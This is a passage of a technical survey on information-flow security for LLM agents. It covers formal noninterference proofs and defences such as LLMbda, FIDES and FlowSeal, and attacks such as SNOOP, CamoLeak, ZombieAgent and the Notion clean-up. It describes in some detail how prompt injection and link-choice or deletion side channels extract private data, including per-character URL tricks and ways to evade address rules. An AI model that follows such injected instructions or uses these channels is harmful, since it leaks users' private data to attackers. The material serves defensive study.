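The smallest candidate for ω assigns each result the larger of its two probabilities, so it is enough to check that these add up to at most 1. For the greetings, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which passes. If "Hello" had probability 0.6 when the secret was 1, the sum would be 1.1, and no extra finished runs could make the columns equal.

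Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, or TIPNI, requires compatibility for every pair of starting points that look the same to the observer. Let C<sub>0</sub> and C<sub>1</sub> be two conversations and e<sub>0</sub> and e<sub>1</sub> two programs with their data. Write ∼<sub>m</sub> for "identical except for what an observer at level m may not see". Then TIPNI(m) is the condition

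C<sub>0</sub> ∼<sub>m</sub> C<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>0</sub> ∼<sub>m</sub> e<sub>1</sub> implies μ<sub>0</sub> ⌣ μ<sub>1</sub>

where μ<sub>0</sub> and μ<sub>1</sub> now describe what that observer sees at the end.

Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish. That definition would reject the greeting program, because every finished run says "Hello" when the secret is 1 but only half do when it is 0. With the definition they settled on, the difference between the two distributions is limited by how often the program fails to finish:

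½ Σ<sub>q</sub> |μ<sub>0</sub>(q) − μ<sub>1</sub>(q)| ≤ ½ (d<sub>0</sub> + d<sub>1</sub>)

d<sub>0</sub> and d<sub>1</sub> are the probabilities of not finishing. Both sides equal 0.25 for the greetings. If a program always finishes, both sides are zero and TIPNI becomes exact noninterference. The left side counts only finished runs. An observer who can tell that a run has stalled learns more, since a stalled greeting proves that the secret is 1.

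To prove that every LLMbda program satisfies TIPNI, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs. It skips a computation and substitutes an empty value as soon as the computation's label rises above what the observer may see. Because it never uses the hidden data, it gives the same distribution for both secrets. It also produces each visible result at least as often as the real program does, since it skips computations that might have stalled. This distribution can therefore serve as the ω in the definition of TIPNI.

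### How much a program can leak by stopping

In *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, Askarov, Hunt and colleagues showed that a program that produces output as it runs can leak more than one bit by failing to finish. Researchers had often defended termination-insensitive guarantees by saying that one bit was the limit. The paper's example program counts upwards, publishes each number, and then enters an endless loop if the number equals the secret, so the last number published is the secret.

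Each number is public, and the program publishes it outside any secret branch, so Jif and two similar tools accept the program. Askarov and colleagues also proved that an attacker can't do much better than this brute-force search. A program that satisfies their version of the condition can vary only in where its output stops. After t outputs there are at most t + 1 possible observations, so an observer learns at most

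log₂(t + 1) bits

For a secret of N bits, with every value equally likely, t outputs raise the chance of guessing it by at most t/2<sup>N</sup>.

On a 3 GHz processor, Askarov and colleagues extracted a 32-bit secret in under six seconds. At the same rate, a credit card number would take about 18½ days, and a 128-bit encryption key would be infeasible to extract. Birgisson and Sabelfeld extracted the card number in under a minute because they could rerun the program with new inputs. Each rerun can reveal another whole bit, whereas within a single run each further bit doubles the number of outputs required.

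TIPNI compares only what the observer sees at the end of a run. In LLMbda, tools such as `send_email` add to a simulated state, which the program returns when it finishes. A real agent would send each email immediately, which makes the counting attack possible. The agent could send numbered public updates and stall when the number reached the balance divided by $10,000. After about 100 updates, the recipient would know the balance to within $10,000, or roughly 6.7 of its 20 bits. Leaking the exact balance this way might take a million updates, which somebody would probably notice.

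### Endorsement, and the insulated theorem

An agent sometimes has to act on untrusted data. Suppose it sorts an untrusted email into one of a few categories and uses the category as the subject of a reply. The email tool rejects the subject because it comes from untrusted data. The program can use `endorse` to mark the category as trusted, and the tool then accepts it. Reviewers can find each such exception by searching for `endorse`.

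LLMbda labels have an integrity part and a confidentiality part, and `endorse` can relax only the integrity part. If a program endorses a secret password, the password stays secret. `endorse` also has no effect in an untrusted branch, so an attacker whose text becomes code can't use that code to endorse more text unless the program has already endorsed the attacker's text by mistake.

Garby and colleagues suggest two further restrictions. One allows only values from a fixed list, much as FIDES limits the quarantined model's answers. The other marks each endorsed value and refuses to endorse it again, which prevents one mistake from leading to another. They show how to build both but don't prove what either achieves.

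Endorsement breaks noninterference for integrity, since its purpose is to let untrusted data affect trusted results. A second theorem, insulated TIPNI, shows that noninterference still holds for confidentiality. For any observer m who sees every value with a sufficiently public label, whether trusted or not, TIPNI(m) holds whatever untrusted inputs an attacker chooses and however the program endorses them. A careless endorsement can therefore send a payment to the wrong account, but it can't bypass the confidentiality labels to leak a secret.

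The proof works for any division of labels into two independent parts. With the parts swapped, it covers declassification, and the integrity guarantee survives.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Garby and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. The theorems hold for every LLMbda program, including those that prompt a model for new code and run it. They don't depend on how the interpreter turns the model's text into code, so an attacker can't get around them by finding text that the interpreter parses oddly.

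The interpreter that calls the language model is the same Lean function that appears in the theorems, whereas security proofs often concern a simplified model of a system, and the real system can behave differently. Garby and colleagues prove that if the language model's replies are random draws, the interpreter's results have exactly the probabilities that TIPNI compares. They assume that each reply depends only on the conversation so far and is otherwise independent of earlier replies. A model service that kept memory between conversations would break this assumption.

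The proofs rule out some simple mistakes as well as subtle leaks. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once it was inserted into a piece of text, an explicit flow that the interpreter should have caught. In LLMbda, a rule that dropped a label like this would have made the proof fail.

The theorems do not cover timing. Two runs with the same result count as the same even if one takes a minute longer or calls the model ten more times, so the slow salary agent would satisfy TIPNI.

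Like the guarantees of ChainCaps and FIDES, the theorems take the labels as given. Developers must also put the checks in the tools. LLMbda tracks the label of a payment's recipient, but a payment tool that doesn't check the label will send the payment whatever the label is.

### The banking benchmark

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called RANDORI in LLMbda to see whether an agent remains usable under such strict tracking. As in CaMeL, a model writes a program and a quarantined model reads the untrusted data. But RANDORI can't use CaMeL's retry loop, because an error that depended on untrusted data would make every later attempt untrusted too.

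Instead, the model writes a program, tests it on made-up data with tools that change nothing, and revises it if it fails. Once a draft works, or the model runs out of attempts, it writes a final version, which runs once on the real account. The test runs don't use the real balance, so their failures reveal nothing about it. However, RANDORI can't recover from an error in the real run. The test runs also don't raise information-flow errors, so one may first appear in the real run, when it is too late to fix.

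Garby and colleagues used AgentDojo's banking suite, which pairs 16 ordinary tasks with nine attacks. They ran each of the 144 pairs three times with each of three models, and two attacks succeeded in the 1,296 runs.

The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed when there was no attack. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL with two of the models.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
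| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RANDORI | 75.0 | 75.0 | 64.6 |
| RANDORI without endorsement | – | 62.5 | 54.2 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7 | – | 70.8 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5 | – | 37.5 |

RANDORI scores about as well as CaMeL does with its policy checks off, and turning the checks on roughly halves CaMeL's score. But there were only 16 tasks, and the 95 percent confidence intervals extend about 19 to 27 points either way, so the real difference between RANDORI and CaMeL without checks could be sizeable.

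The comparison with the policy checks on also favours RANDORI, which has looser policies than CaMeL and can endorse data. Without endorsement, RANDORI's score with MiMo-v2.5 drops by about 10 points but is still about 17 points higher than CaMeL's. The looser policies may explain much of the remaining gap. The results show that an agent with this proof can be about as useful as one without any checks, but they don't show that a proof makes an agent more useful.

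The security result provides little evidence about the branch tracking itself. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file read that would never appear in a program for the user's task, so writing the program first is usually enough to stop it. Even without policy checks, CaMeL resisted the attack in all but five of 622 completed runs. Two of the five came from a task that instructed the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any tool calls specified in the file, which gave the attacker the control that the two-model design is supposed to prevent. The benchmark also scores security by whether the attacker's task succeeded, so it wouldn't detect an agent leaking the balance through its choice of actions.

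Both successful attacks on RANDORI exploited endorsement. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. RANDORI's program endorsed the details and paid. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, the labels blocked this attack, but they also blocked the same task when nobody had tampered with the file.

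Neither suggested restriction would have helped. The program endorsed each detail only once, so marking endorsed values would have changed nothing. An account number can't come from a short fixed list, so a limit on the number of values would have stopped genuine payments too. The user had told the agent to trust the file, and the labels recorded that decision correctly.

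## Leaks through which page an agent opens

AgentDojo, the benchmark behind the CaMeL and RANDORI figures, can't detect leaks through an agent's choice of actions. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of leak in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* by building SNOOP, an attack in which a website offers an AI agent a series of links and infers what the user asked from the ones the agent opens. None of the agent's requests contains the user's question or any text taken from it.

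The attacker needs a website and a way to place a link to it on a page the agent will read. The attacker doesn't know the user's question, or even the topic of the page that carries the link, and sees only the requests that reach that website.

### Four links, two bits

In Liang and colleagues' running example, a user asks a research agent why influenza can be more deadly than COVID-19 for children. The agent splits the question into subtasks. While researching immune responses, it reads a medical page whose link to additional references leads to the attacker's site. The site links to a page on clinical outcomes and a page on biological mechanisms, and the agent opens the one on mechanisms. That page links to one on immune response and one on pathogenesis (how a disease develops), and the agent opens the one on immune response. The two addresses in the attacker's log are short and meaningless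 in themselves, but the attacker knows which topic each one stands for.

The salary agent leaked in the same way when it chose between pages A and B, but in SNOOP the attacker writes the menu and can follow each answer with a more detailed question. The agent also needs no instruction to reveal anything, because it opens the page that looks most useful for its task.

Four links can carry two bits, but only if all four are equally likely beforehand and the agent always picks the one that matches its task. Liang and colleagues tested agents on pages with four topics, exactly one of which matched what the agent was looking for. When an agent opened a link, its choice identified the right topic 93.8 percent of the time. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the other links, each choice reveals

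log₂ k − H(p) − (1 − p) log₂(k − 1) bits

where k is the number of links, p is the accuracy and H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. For k = 4 and p = 0.938, this comes to about 1.57 bits.

### Six signals compared

A website can observe more than which link an agent opens. Liang and colleagues encoded the same four topics in six different signals and measured how well each worked. In the table, k is the number of topics, m is the number of pages the agent puts in order, and b is the number of delays or sizes the site can tell apart.

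| Signal | How the agent reveals its topic | Most it can carry | Trials with a signal | Accuracy when there is one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice | Opens one of four links | log₂ k | 98.7% | 93.8% |
| Binary | Opens or ignores a single link, in two rounds | 1 bit per round | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| Count | Pages through a list until it finds its topic | log₂ k | 90.2% | 73.5% |
| Sequence | Opens three pages in order of relevance | log₂ m! | 94.1% | 67.9% |
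| Size | Requests only the part of a file it needs | log₂ b | 41.5% | 62.4% |
| Timing | Continues after a delay that depends on its topic | log₂ b | 87.3% | 58.6% |

A random guess would be right 25 percent of the time. By the same formula, the timing signal leaks about 0.37 bits when it appears, less than a quarter of what a choice leaks. A timing probe also takes 26.5 seconds, compared with 6.4 for a choice.

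The weaker signals depend on how an agent fetches pages as well as on what it is looking for. An agent may open several pages at once, which scrambles their order, or reuse a stored copy, which makes the count inaccurate. The size signal usually fails because many agents download the whole file. With the binary signal, a missing request counts as a "no", so a request that fails for an unrelated reason gives a wrong answer.

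The timing result concerns a delay that the website tries to induce, so it is poor evidence about how much someone could learn by timing an agent's ordinary traffic.

### Why SNOOP narrows the topic step by step

When Liang and colleagues increased the number of links on a page from four to 16, accuracy fell from 93.8 to 50 percent. A page with 16 links could in theory carry four bits, twice as much as a page with four, but at 50 percent accuracy the formula gives about 1.05 bits, which is less than the four-link page reveals. When the topics overlapped, accuracy was 62 percent with four links and 13 percent with 16.

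Asking for more detail in a single question also works badly. For topics four levels deep, a one-step probe found the right answer 14 percent of the time, while a series of progressively narrower questions found it 49 percent of the time. If every level had been as reliable as the first, the series would have succeeded in 0.938<sup>4</sup> ≈ 77 percent of trials, so the agents evidently found the more specific choices harder to make consistently.

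SNOOP therefore builds a tree from a fixed list of broad subjects. When the agent opens a link, SNOOP looks up narrower topics, related things or attributes in reference sources, such as a medical vocabulary for health questions. A language model adds what those sources lack, and the results become the next page of links. If the user is researching stress, for example, the next page might list work, family, money and studies as possible causes.

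Agents switch between subtasks and don't always cooperate, so SNOOP stores its progress on the attacker's server. After a failed probe, it first repeats the question, then goes back a level and offers broader topics, and finally switches to another subtask. When it has used all its allowed probes, a language model reconstructs the user's question from the recorded choices.

### What the website recovered

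Liang and colleagues tested SNOOP on two coding agents that also do general tasks (Codex and OpenHands) and two research agents (IterResearch and Open Deep Research). They ran each with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The tasks were 500 questions from the StackExchange sites and 378 conversation turns from iKAT, a dataset in which 26 invented users talk to an assistant about topics like choosing a university or coping with acid reflux.

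The score was F1, which combines precision (how much of what the attacker recovered was right) with recall (how much of the truth the attacker recovered). The truth was either a set of a question's most important concepts or a profile of facts about a user, such as location, job and interests.

| Agent | StackExchange trials with readable choices | F1 for StackExchange questions | F1 for iKAT profiles |
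| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 92% | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| OpenHands | 100% | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| IterResearch | 97% | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Open Deep Research | 88% | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Average | 94% | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The choice of agent mattered more than the choice of model. Liang and colleagues suggest that agents like Codex expose each decision as a separate request, while research agents summarize and delegate, which makes their decisions harder to trace. F1 on StackExchange also differed by subject, at 0.93 for finance and 0.63 for technology, perhaps because some fields divide into more clearly distinct topics than others.

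SNOOP needed only about 6.5 probes per StackExchange question. If every page had offered four links, those choices could have carried at most 13 bits, enough to single out one of about 8,000 paths but far too few to spell out a question. The attacker can still reconstruct the question because the topics on each page are meaningful in themselves, and the language model that reconstructs it has learned which concepts usually occur together.

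The model may have just been guessing well. To check, Liang and colleagues replaced each observed choice with a random one and left everything else unchanged. With Codex and GPT-5.5, F1 on StackExchange fell from 0.81 to 0.10. A reconstruction from only the broad subject, without any choices, scored 0.13. The agent's choices therefore account for most of what SNOOP recovered.

The main scores still somewhat overstate SNOOP's accuracy. The 0.89 covers only questions for which SNOOP got readable choices, and counting the rest as zero would lower it to roughly 0.84. The scoring also gives half credit for a nearby broader or narrower concept, such as "endocrine disease" when the user asked about type 2 diabetes. SNOOP identified the main purpose of the question, such as comparing two things or getting a recommendation, only 70 percent of the time, so an attacker would usually learn the topic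 of a user's question but less often what the user wanted to know about it.

The experiment also ran on a stored copy of the web. Liang and colleagues first observed which pages the agents opened early in their tasks, and then added the attacker's link to 2,600 of them. A real attacker would have to place links without knowing which pages the agents would open. The results are good evidence of what a website can learn from an agent that visits it, but not of how often agents would visit an attacker's site.

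The secret in these tests was the user's question and conversation. A person who clicks through a website similarly reveals their interests, and a search engine sees the query directly. Liang and colleagues didn't test whether a site could recover a salary from a payroll file that the agent had read for some other purpose. The site could do so if the salary affected which links were useful, or if the site gave the agent instructions about which to open. If the agent had no reason to connect its choices to the salary, they would reveal little about it.

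A user would have trouble noticing the attack. With Codex and GPT-5.5, the agent's answers covered 87 percent of the concepts in the accepted StackExchange answers, compared with 93 percent without SNOOP, and were typically 1.3 times as long.

### Four defences, including FIDES

Liang and colleagues then added four existing defences to the agents. Spotlighting marks text from the web so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. Firewalls removes suspicious instructions from incoming pages and unnecessary private details from outgoing requests. Task Shield uses a model to judge whether each action contributes to the user's task. FIDES checks labels.

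| Defence | F1 for StackExchange questions | F1 for iKAT profiles | StackExchange trials with readable choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.89 | 0.80 | 94% |
| Spotlighting | 0.86 | 0.77 | 89% |
| Firewalls | 0.88 | 0.77 | 87% |
| Task Shield | 0.88 | 0.77 | 88% |
| FIDES | 0.87 | 0.77 | 92% |

No defence reduced F1 by more than 0.03. This isn't surprising for the first three, because SNOOP's pages don't need to contain a hostile instruction, the requests contain no private details, and opening a relevant reference contributes to the task.

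The FIDES result is harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues used two levels of secrecy and two levels of trust. They labelled the user's question and other private context confidential, labelled web content untrusted, and checked outgoing actions against these labels. But Costa and colleagues designed FIDES assuming that the user's messages are public. Under that assumption, an attacker who recovers the question hasn't broken any policy.

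Labelling the question confidential should have made FIDES much stricter, because the context is then confidential from the first message, and so is every address the model writes. If the policy had allowed only public data into web requests, FIDES would have refused all of them, including the first search, and SNOOP would have recovered nothing. But SNOOP got readable choices in 92 percent of the StackExchange trials, so the check must have let most requests through. Liang and colleagues list the labels but not the rule for refusing requests. The check may have exempted web requests, or it may have treated an address copied from a web page as public even when a confidential question determined which address the agent copied. The second possibility would be the same gap that lets FIDES post one of two public articles depending on a salary.

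In either case, the result doesn't contradict FIDES' guarantee of explicit secrecy, because replaying a request for the page about immune responses puts the same line in the attacker's log regardless of the user's private data. SNOOP shows that an attacker can learn a good deal from the agent's choice of page, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

Microsoft's rule for read-only tools that access the open web requires all their arguments to be public. If the system labelled the question confidential and gave that label to every address the model chose, the rule would stop SNOOP, but it would also stop the agent from looking anything up. A user who wants an agent to research a confidential question on the open web has to accept that some websites will learn something about it, and the practical problem is to limit how much they learn.

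### Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval

To limit this leak, Liang and colleagues propose Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval (SOR), in which the agent's software downloads every page linked from the current one, regardless of what the user asked, and stores the copies locally. The agent then chooses among the copies, so its choice isn't visible to the website. If the agent needs a page that isn't stored, the software fetches it in a batch with randomly chosen others, in random order.

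For the salary agent, the first step would fetch both page A and page B regardless of the salary. The operator would see the same two requests either way, as noninterference requires for that choice. The agent's decision to visit the site at all can still depend on a secret.

| | Without SOR | With SOR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StackExchange questions: precision | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| StackExchange questions: recall | 0.92 | 0.91 |
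| StackExchange questions: F1 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| iKAT profiles: precision | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| iKAT profiles: recall | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| iKAT profiles: F1 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

The attacker still finds nearly all the right concepts, because the software fetches the right pages along with the others, but about seven in ten of the concepts on the attacker's list are now wrong. The agents made 4.3 to 4.5 times as many page fetches, while their use of the language model rose by only 10 to 30 percent, because the software doesn't need a model to download pages.

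An F1 of 0.39 is a large improvement but well short of complete protection. The weak point is probably the last step, in which real requests are sent with random ones. Suppose each batch holds one page the agent needs and three drawn at random from pages on 15 other topics, and the attacker can get the agent to look for the same topic twice. A given wrong topic appears in one batch with probability 3/15 = 0.2 and in both with probability 0.04, so on average only 15 × 0.04 = 0.6 wrong topics appear in both batches alongside the right one. Liang and colleagues tested SOR against SNOOP without adapting SNOOP to the defence, and an attacker who knew about the defence could try something like this.

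Downloading every link also has side effects that choosing among them would not have. Some links trigger an action when a program opens them, such as confirming a subscription, and SOR's software could not identify those links from the address alone.

### Silent Egress, where the address contains the secret

SNOOP is an unusually indirect way to get data out of an agent. The simpler method, an explicit flow, is to have the agent write the secret into a web address and then open it. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) studies this method. A user asks an agent to summarize a page, and the page's text or hidden description contains an instruction to make a web request that includes an access key from the agent's context. The agent made the request in 423 of 480 runs. In 95 percent of the successful attacks, the summary the user received gave no sign of the request.

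The test was deliberately easy for the attacker. The agent used a small model, Qwen 2.5 with seven billion parameters, and had the key in plain view. In a smaller test with 30 runs per defence, 67 percent of attacks still succeeded when the agent's instructions included a firm warning. A list of permitted web domains stopped every attack, as did a filter that looked for words such as "password" or "token" in the address.

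Such filters depend on recognizing the secret. When Lan and colleagues had the agent split the key into four fragments and send them in separate requests, the share of runs in which the first request contained recognizable sensitive data fell from 97 to 26 percent. A taint tracker would avoid this problem, because each fragment carries the same label as the whole secret. Lan and colleagues recommend this kind of tracking, with web content labelled as tainted and network requests as sinks.

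SNOOP's requests contain nothing that a content filter could detect. The list of permitted domains would also stop SNOOP if the attacker's site weren't on it, but a research agent that can visit only a short list of sites is of limited use.

### CamoLeak and ZombieAgent

Companies responded to leaks through web addresses by preventing their agents from composing new ones. Researchers then found that an agent could still leak information through its choice of which existing address to open.

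Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes a flaw that one of its researchers found in June 2025 in GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers. An outsider could hide instructions in a comment on proposed code changes, and Copilot would follow them with the access rights of whoever asked it about the changes. GitHub already blocked images from outside sites unless they came through its image proxy, Camo, which accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed. Copilot couldn't sign addresses, so it couldn't put stolen text into a working one.

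The researcher got around this by having GitHub sign one address for each letter and symbol in advance. The hidden instructions told Copilot to display a piece of private text as a row of invisible images, one per character. The order in which the user's browser requested the images spelled out the text. The researcher used this method to obtain the description of an unpublished security flaw from a private project. GitHub fixed the problem by turning off images in Copilot Chat, a change it had made by 14 August 2025. According to Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration*, GitHub also blocked this use of Camo.

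Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports much the same attack on ChatGPT. OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it received them. A malicious email supplied one address for each letter and digit and one for the space, and ChatGPT spelled out private data from the user's mailbox by opening them in sequence. To keep the characters in order, the attacker could prepare a separate set of addresses for each position in the text. Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

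No address in either attack contained anything secret. The information lay entirely in which address the agent opened, just as Denning and Denning's one-line program copies x into y by writing only constants. These attacks copied text exactly, whereas SNOOP recovers a topic. With 37 addresses, each request carries up to log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2 bits. Ten addresses, one per digit, would reveal the five-digit salary in five requests, while choosing between two pages each time would take 17. An implicit flow can therefore be about as fast as an explicit one if the attacker prepares enough addresses and the agent follows instructions.

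CamoLeak and ZombieAgent depended on prompt injection, so an integrity check could have stopped them. For instance, if FIDES' policy for consequential actions covered opening an address, an agent whose context contained the malicious email couldn't have opened any. SNOOP gives such a check less to flag, but it too needs the agent to act on untrusted content, since the links come from a stranger's page. An agent that never acted on links from untrusted pages would be safe from all three attacks, but it could hardly browse the web.

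### Rules about which addresses an agent may open

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) sets out a rule stricter than a ban on altering addresses. An agent may open an address without asking the user only if OpenAI's web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI reasons that an address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain private data from it. OpenAI applies the same mechanism to page visits in its Atlas browser and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, its research agent.

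This works well against explicit flows like the one in *Silent Egress*. It should also hinder SNOOP, which creates its pages during the attack, before a crawler could have seen them. But an attacker could publish a fixed set of questions ahead of time. Four levels with four links per page require 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 pages, which is small for a website.

An attacker can also spell out text by assigning a letter or digit to each of 36 pages that the crawler already knows, and anyone with a sizeable blog probably has that many, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. The post notes that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges this weakness. To stop an attacker from reusing the page for a given letter, the post suggests storing each page for a few minutes or refusing to open the same address twice in a session.

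A ban on repeat visits would slow the attack down but wouldn't stop it from leaking a salary. Without repeating a visit, an agent could still convey one bit through each of 17 known pages by either visiting or skipping it. In practice this would be less reliable than spelling out the salary, because the attacker would have to treat the absence of a visit as information.

Anthropic chose a different rule for Claude's web-fetching tool, which could open only addresses that the user had entered, that a web search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already fetched (Willison, 2026). A researcher, Ayush Paul, found a way around this rule. He built a site that presented itself as a directory and told Claude to find its user's profile by following links one letter at a time. Each page linked to the next set of letters, so Claude never had to compose an address. The links Claude followed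 revealed the user's name, home city and employer to the site. The site showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder for others to discover.

Anthropic closed the gap by no longer letting the tool follow links from pages it has fetched. This change would also stop SNOOP, which relies on the agent going from one page of links to the next, but it prevents Claude from following an honest site's links unless they turn up in a search. Anthropic warns developers that the tool still carries some risk even though Claude can't construct addresses, and advises them not to combine it with untrusted input and sensitive data. An attacker with several pages in the same search results could still learn something from which one Claude opens.

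## Leaks through what an agent deletes or leaves alone

An attacker who shares a document with an agent can learn private information from what the agent changes and what it leaves alone, without the agent visiting a website. Minsun Shim and colleagues built an attack that does this in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. In their running example, Jane's agent holds Mark's mental health diagnoses. Mark's ex-wife, Emily, creates a page in Notion, a shared-document program, and fills it with true and false statements about his health. She asks the agent to tidy the page by deleting every statement that doesn't match its records. The agent deletes the false statements, and the true ones remain for Emily to read.

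Emily wrote every word on the page, so the agent has disclosed no content from Mark's records. The information flow is implicit, as it is when an agent reveals something by choosing which page to open.

### Counting the bits in a clean-up

A list of n entries has 2<sup>n</sup> possible outcomes, so one clean-up reveals at most n bits. The actual amount depends on what Emily knows beforehand.

| What Emily knows about the list | Average bits revealed | With n = 6 |
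| --- | --- | --- |
| Each entry is equally likely to be true or false | n | 6 |
| Exactly k entries are true | log<sub>2</sub> (n choose k) | 4.3 (k = 3) |
| Each entry is true with probability p | n H(p) | 2.8 (p = 0.1) |
| Exactly one entry is true | log<sub>2</sub> n | 2.6 |

(The first and third rows assume that the entries are independent, and all four assume that the agent makes no mistakes.)

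A deleted entry tells an attacker that a guess was wrong, just as a failed log-in does, a point Sabelfeld and Sands make about log-ins in *Declassification*. Shim and colleagues note that the attacker has to know enough about the victim to list plausible guesses. Careful wording reduces the number of entries needed. Emily might need 100,000 entries like "the salary is $48,000" to find a salary among 100,000 possibilities. If she instead numbers the possibilities in binary and writes one entry per digit, each stating that the digit is 1, she needs only 17 entries, and a single clean-up reveals the salary.

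### Two explicit flows in disguise

Shim and colleagues call the clean-up a Semantic Obfuscation Attack and test it alongside two other attacks. In the Collaborative Workspace Lure, Emily shares a half-finished page with a blank section for Jane's professional notes, and the agent fills it in with Mark's diagnoses. In the Channel Decoupling Attack, the agent gets an email with instructions to reply only "completed", while a separate Notion page contains instructions to write the details of Mark's case there. Both are explicit flows, since the agent writes the secret where Emily can read it. The model doesn't recognize the disguised task as a disclosure, but a taint tracker would detect labelled text going to an outsider.

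The main defences in the test were prompts found by an automated search. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) had a language model repeatedly improve an attacker's instructions and then the defending agent's. Their second defence, D2, instructs the agent to behave as a state machine. When someone requests information, the agent must check who is asking, ask the data's owner for consent, and wait for a reply from the owner's account. Shim and colleagues ran the search for another round to get D3.

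The table shows the average percentage of sensitive items that leaked across 105 scenarios, each run three times with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent. The first column gives results for an older attack in which the attacker forges the owner's consent. The last row gives results for FlowSeal, the defence Shim and colleagues propose.

| Defence | Forged consent | Workspace Lure | Clean-up | Channel Decoupling |
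| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D1 | 3.4 | 31.8 | 54.7 | 13.3 |
| D2 | 1.9 | 52.2 | 75.6 | 43.8 |
| D3 | 1.2 | 51.8 | 69.7 | 39.7 |
| FlowSeal | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

D2 and D3 defend better than D1 against forged consent but worse against all three new attacks. D2's procedure starts only if the model decides it has received a request for information. In one recorded run of the Workspace Lure, the agent decided it was looking at "an internal coordination task" and skipped the consent check.

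The 75.6 percent figure is a poor estimate of how much agents leak purely by deleting. The benchmark's measure, which Zhang and Yang designed for ordinary disclosure, checks whether sensitive information appears in the agent's actions, and a deletion alone contains none. An agent can also clean up the page by writing out the true entries, which is an explicit flow, and the published figures don't separate those leaks from leaks through deletion.

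### FlowSeal's labels, interceptor and judge

FlowSeal moves the decision out of the conversation that the attacker controls. Before the agent starts, the owner or an automatic process registers each sensitive record with its text, its owner and the people allowed to receive it. Much of this can come from existing data, such as the sender of an email or the permissions on a document. The agent gets tools for listing the protected records and asking their owners for consent, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the agent using them.

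An interceptor, which is ordinary code, handles every tool call. If the call reads something, the interceptor runs it and records any protected records in the result. If the call writes or shares something, the interceptor checks the destination, allowing writes to trusted people and blocking writes to blacklisted ones. For everyone else, it sends the proposed output to a separate language model, along with the protected records that the recipient isn't allowed to have. This model is not given the agent's conversation. It returns SAFE if the output contains nothing derived from the records, and BLOCKED if the output reveals, confirms, denies or paraphrases any of them.

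In the notation of labels, the agent may write content c to destination d only if

ℓ(c) ⊑ ℓ(d) or declassify(c, d) = SAFE

where declassify is the judge. The theorem is that no run of the agent can write content derived from a protected record to an unauthorized destination, unless the judge wrongly answers SAFE. The proof is short. Every write goes through the check, and once the agent has read a protected record, everything it writes carries a label too strict for an outsider. Only the judge can then release it.

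The theorem guarantees that the judge is consulted, but not that its decisions are correct. FIDES limits a release by restricting the type of an answer, whereas FlowSeal's judge can approve text of any length. Shim and colleagues assume that the tools work as intended and treat prompt injection and side channels such as traffic analysis as out of scope.

Leaving out prompt injection matters for the judge, even though Emily can't talk to it. The judge reads text that the agent may have copied from her page, and that text could include instructions for the judge.

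### Leakage and usefulness

Across eight attacks, FlowSeal leaked between 0 and 3.3 percent of sensitive items. The highest rate came from conversations adapted from another benchmark, ConVerse. In one of those failures, the agent revealed a health detail that nobody had registered as protected, so the judge had nothing to compare it with.

FlowSeal completed 72.4 percent of harmless requests, such as one for general advice on supporting Mark as a co-parent. The best of the prompts, D1, completed 75.9 percent, while D2 completed only 44.7 percent. Shim and colleagues also replaced or removed parts of FlowSeal and tested the altered versions against the Workspace Lure.

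| Version | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless requests completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Judge always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0% |
| Judge always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| No interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |

Without a working judge, FlowSeal is either useless or leaky. The leakage in the second row is also odd, because by the theorem there should be none when the judge never answers SAFE. Either the evaluator miscounted a few runs or some data left by a route that the interceptor didn't check.

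The harmless requests never call for sensitive data. In a separate test, the recipient had a legitimate reason to ask for the records and the owner would consent if asked. FlowSeal's agent delivered 32.7 percent of the records, compared with 61.0 to 85.6 percent for the other defences. Shim and colleagues attribute the gap to the agent asking for consent less often, about 0.71 times per run against 0.92 to 1.01 for the others. That can't fully explain it, because the agent also delivered fewer records each time it asked.

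### The live test

Shim and colleagues then ran the clean-up attack on real Gmail and Notion accounts to compare FlowSeal with PrivacyChecker, in which a model judges each flow of information but only advises the agent. With PrivacyChecker, 34.7 percent of the sensitive items leaked, and with FlowSeal none did.

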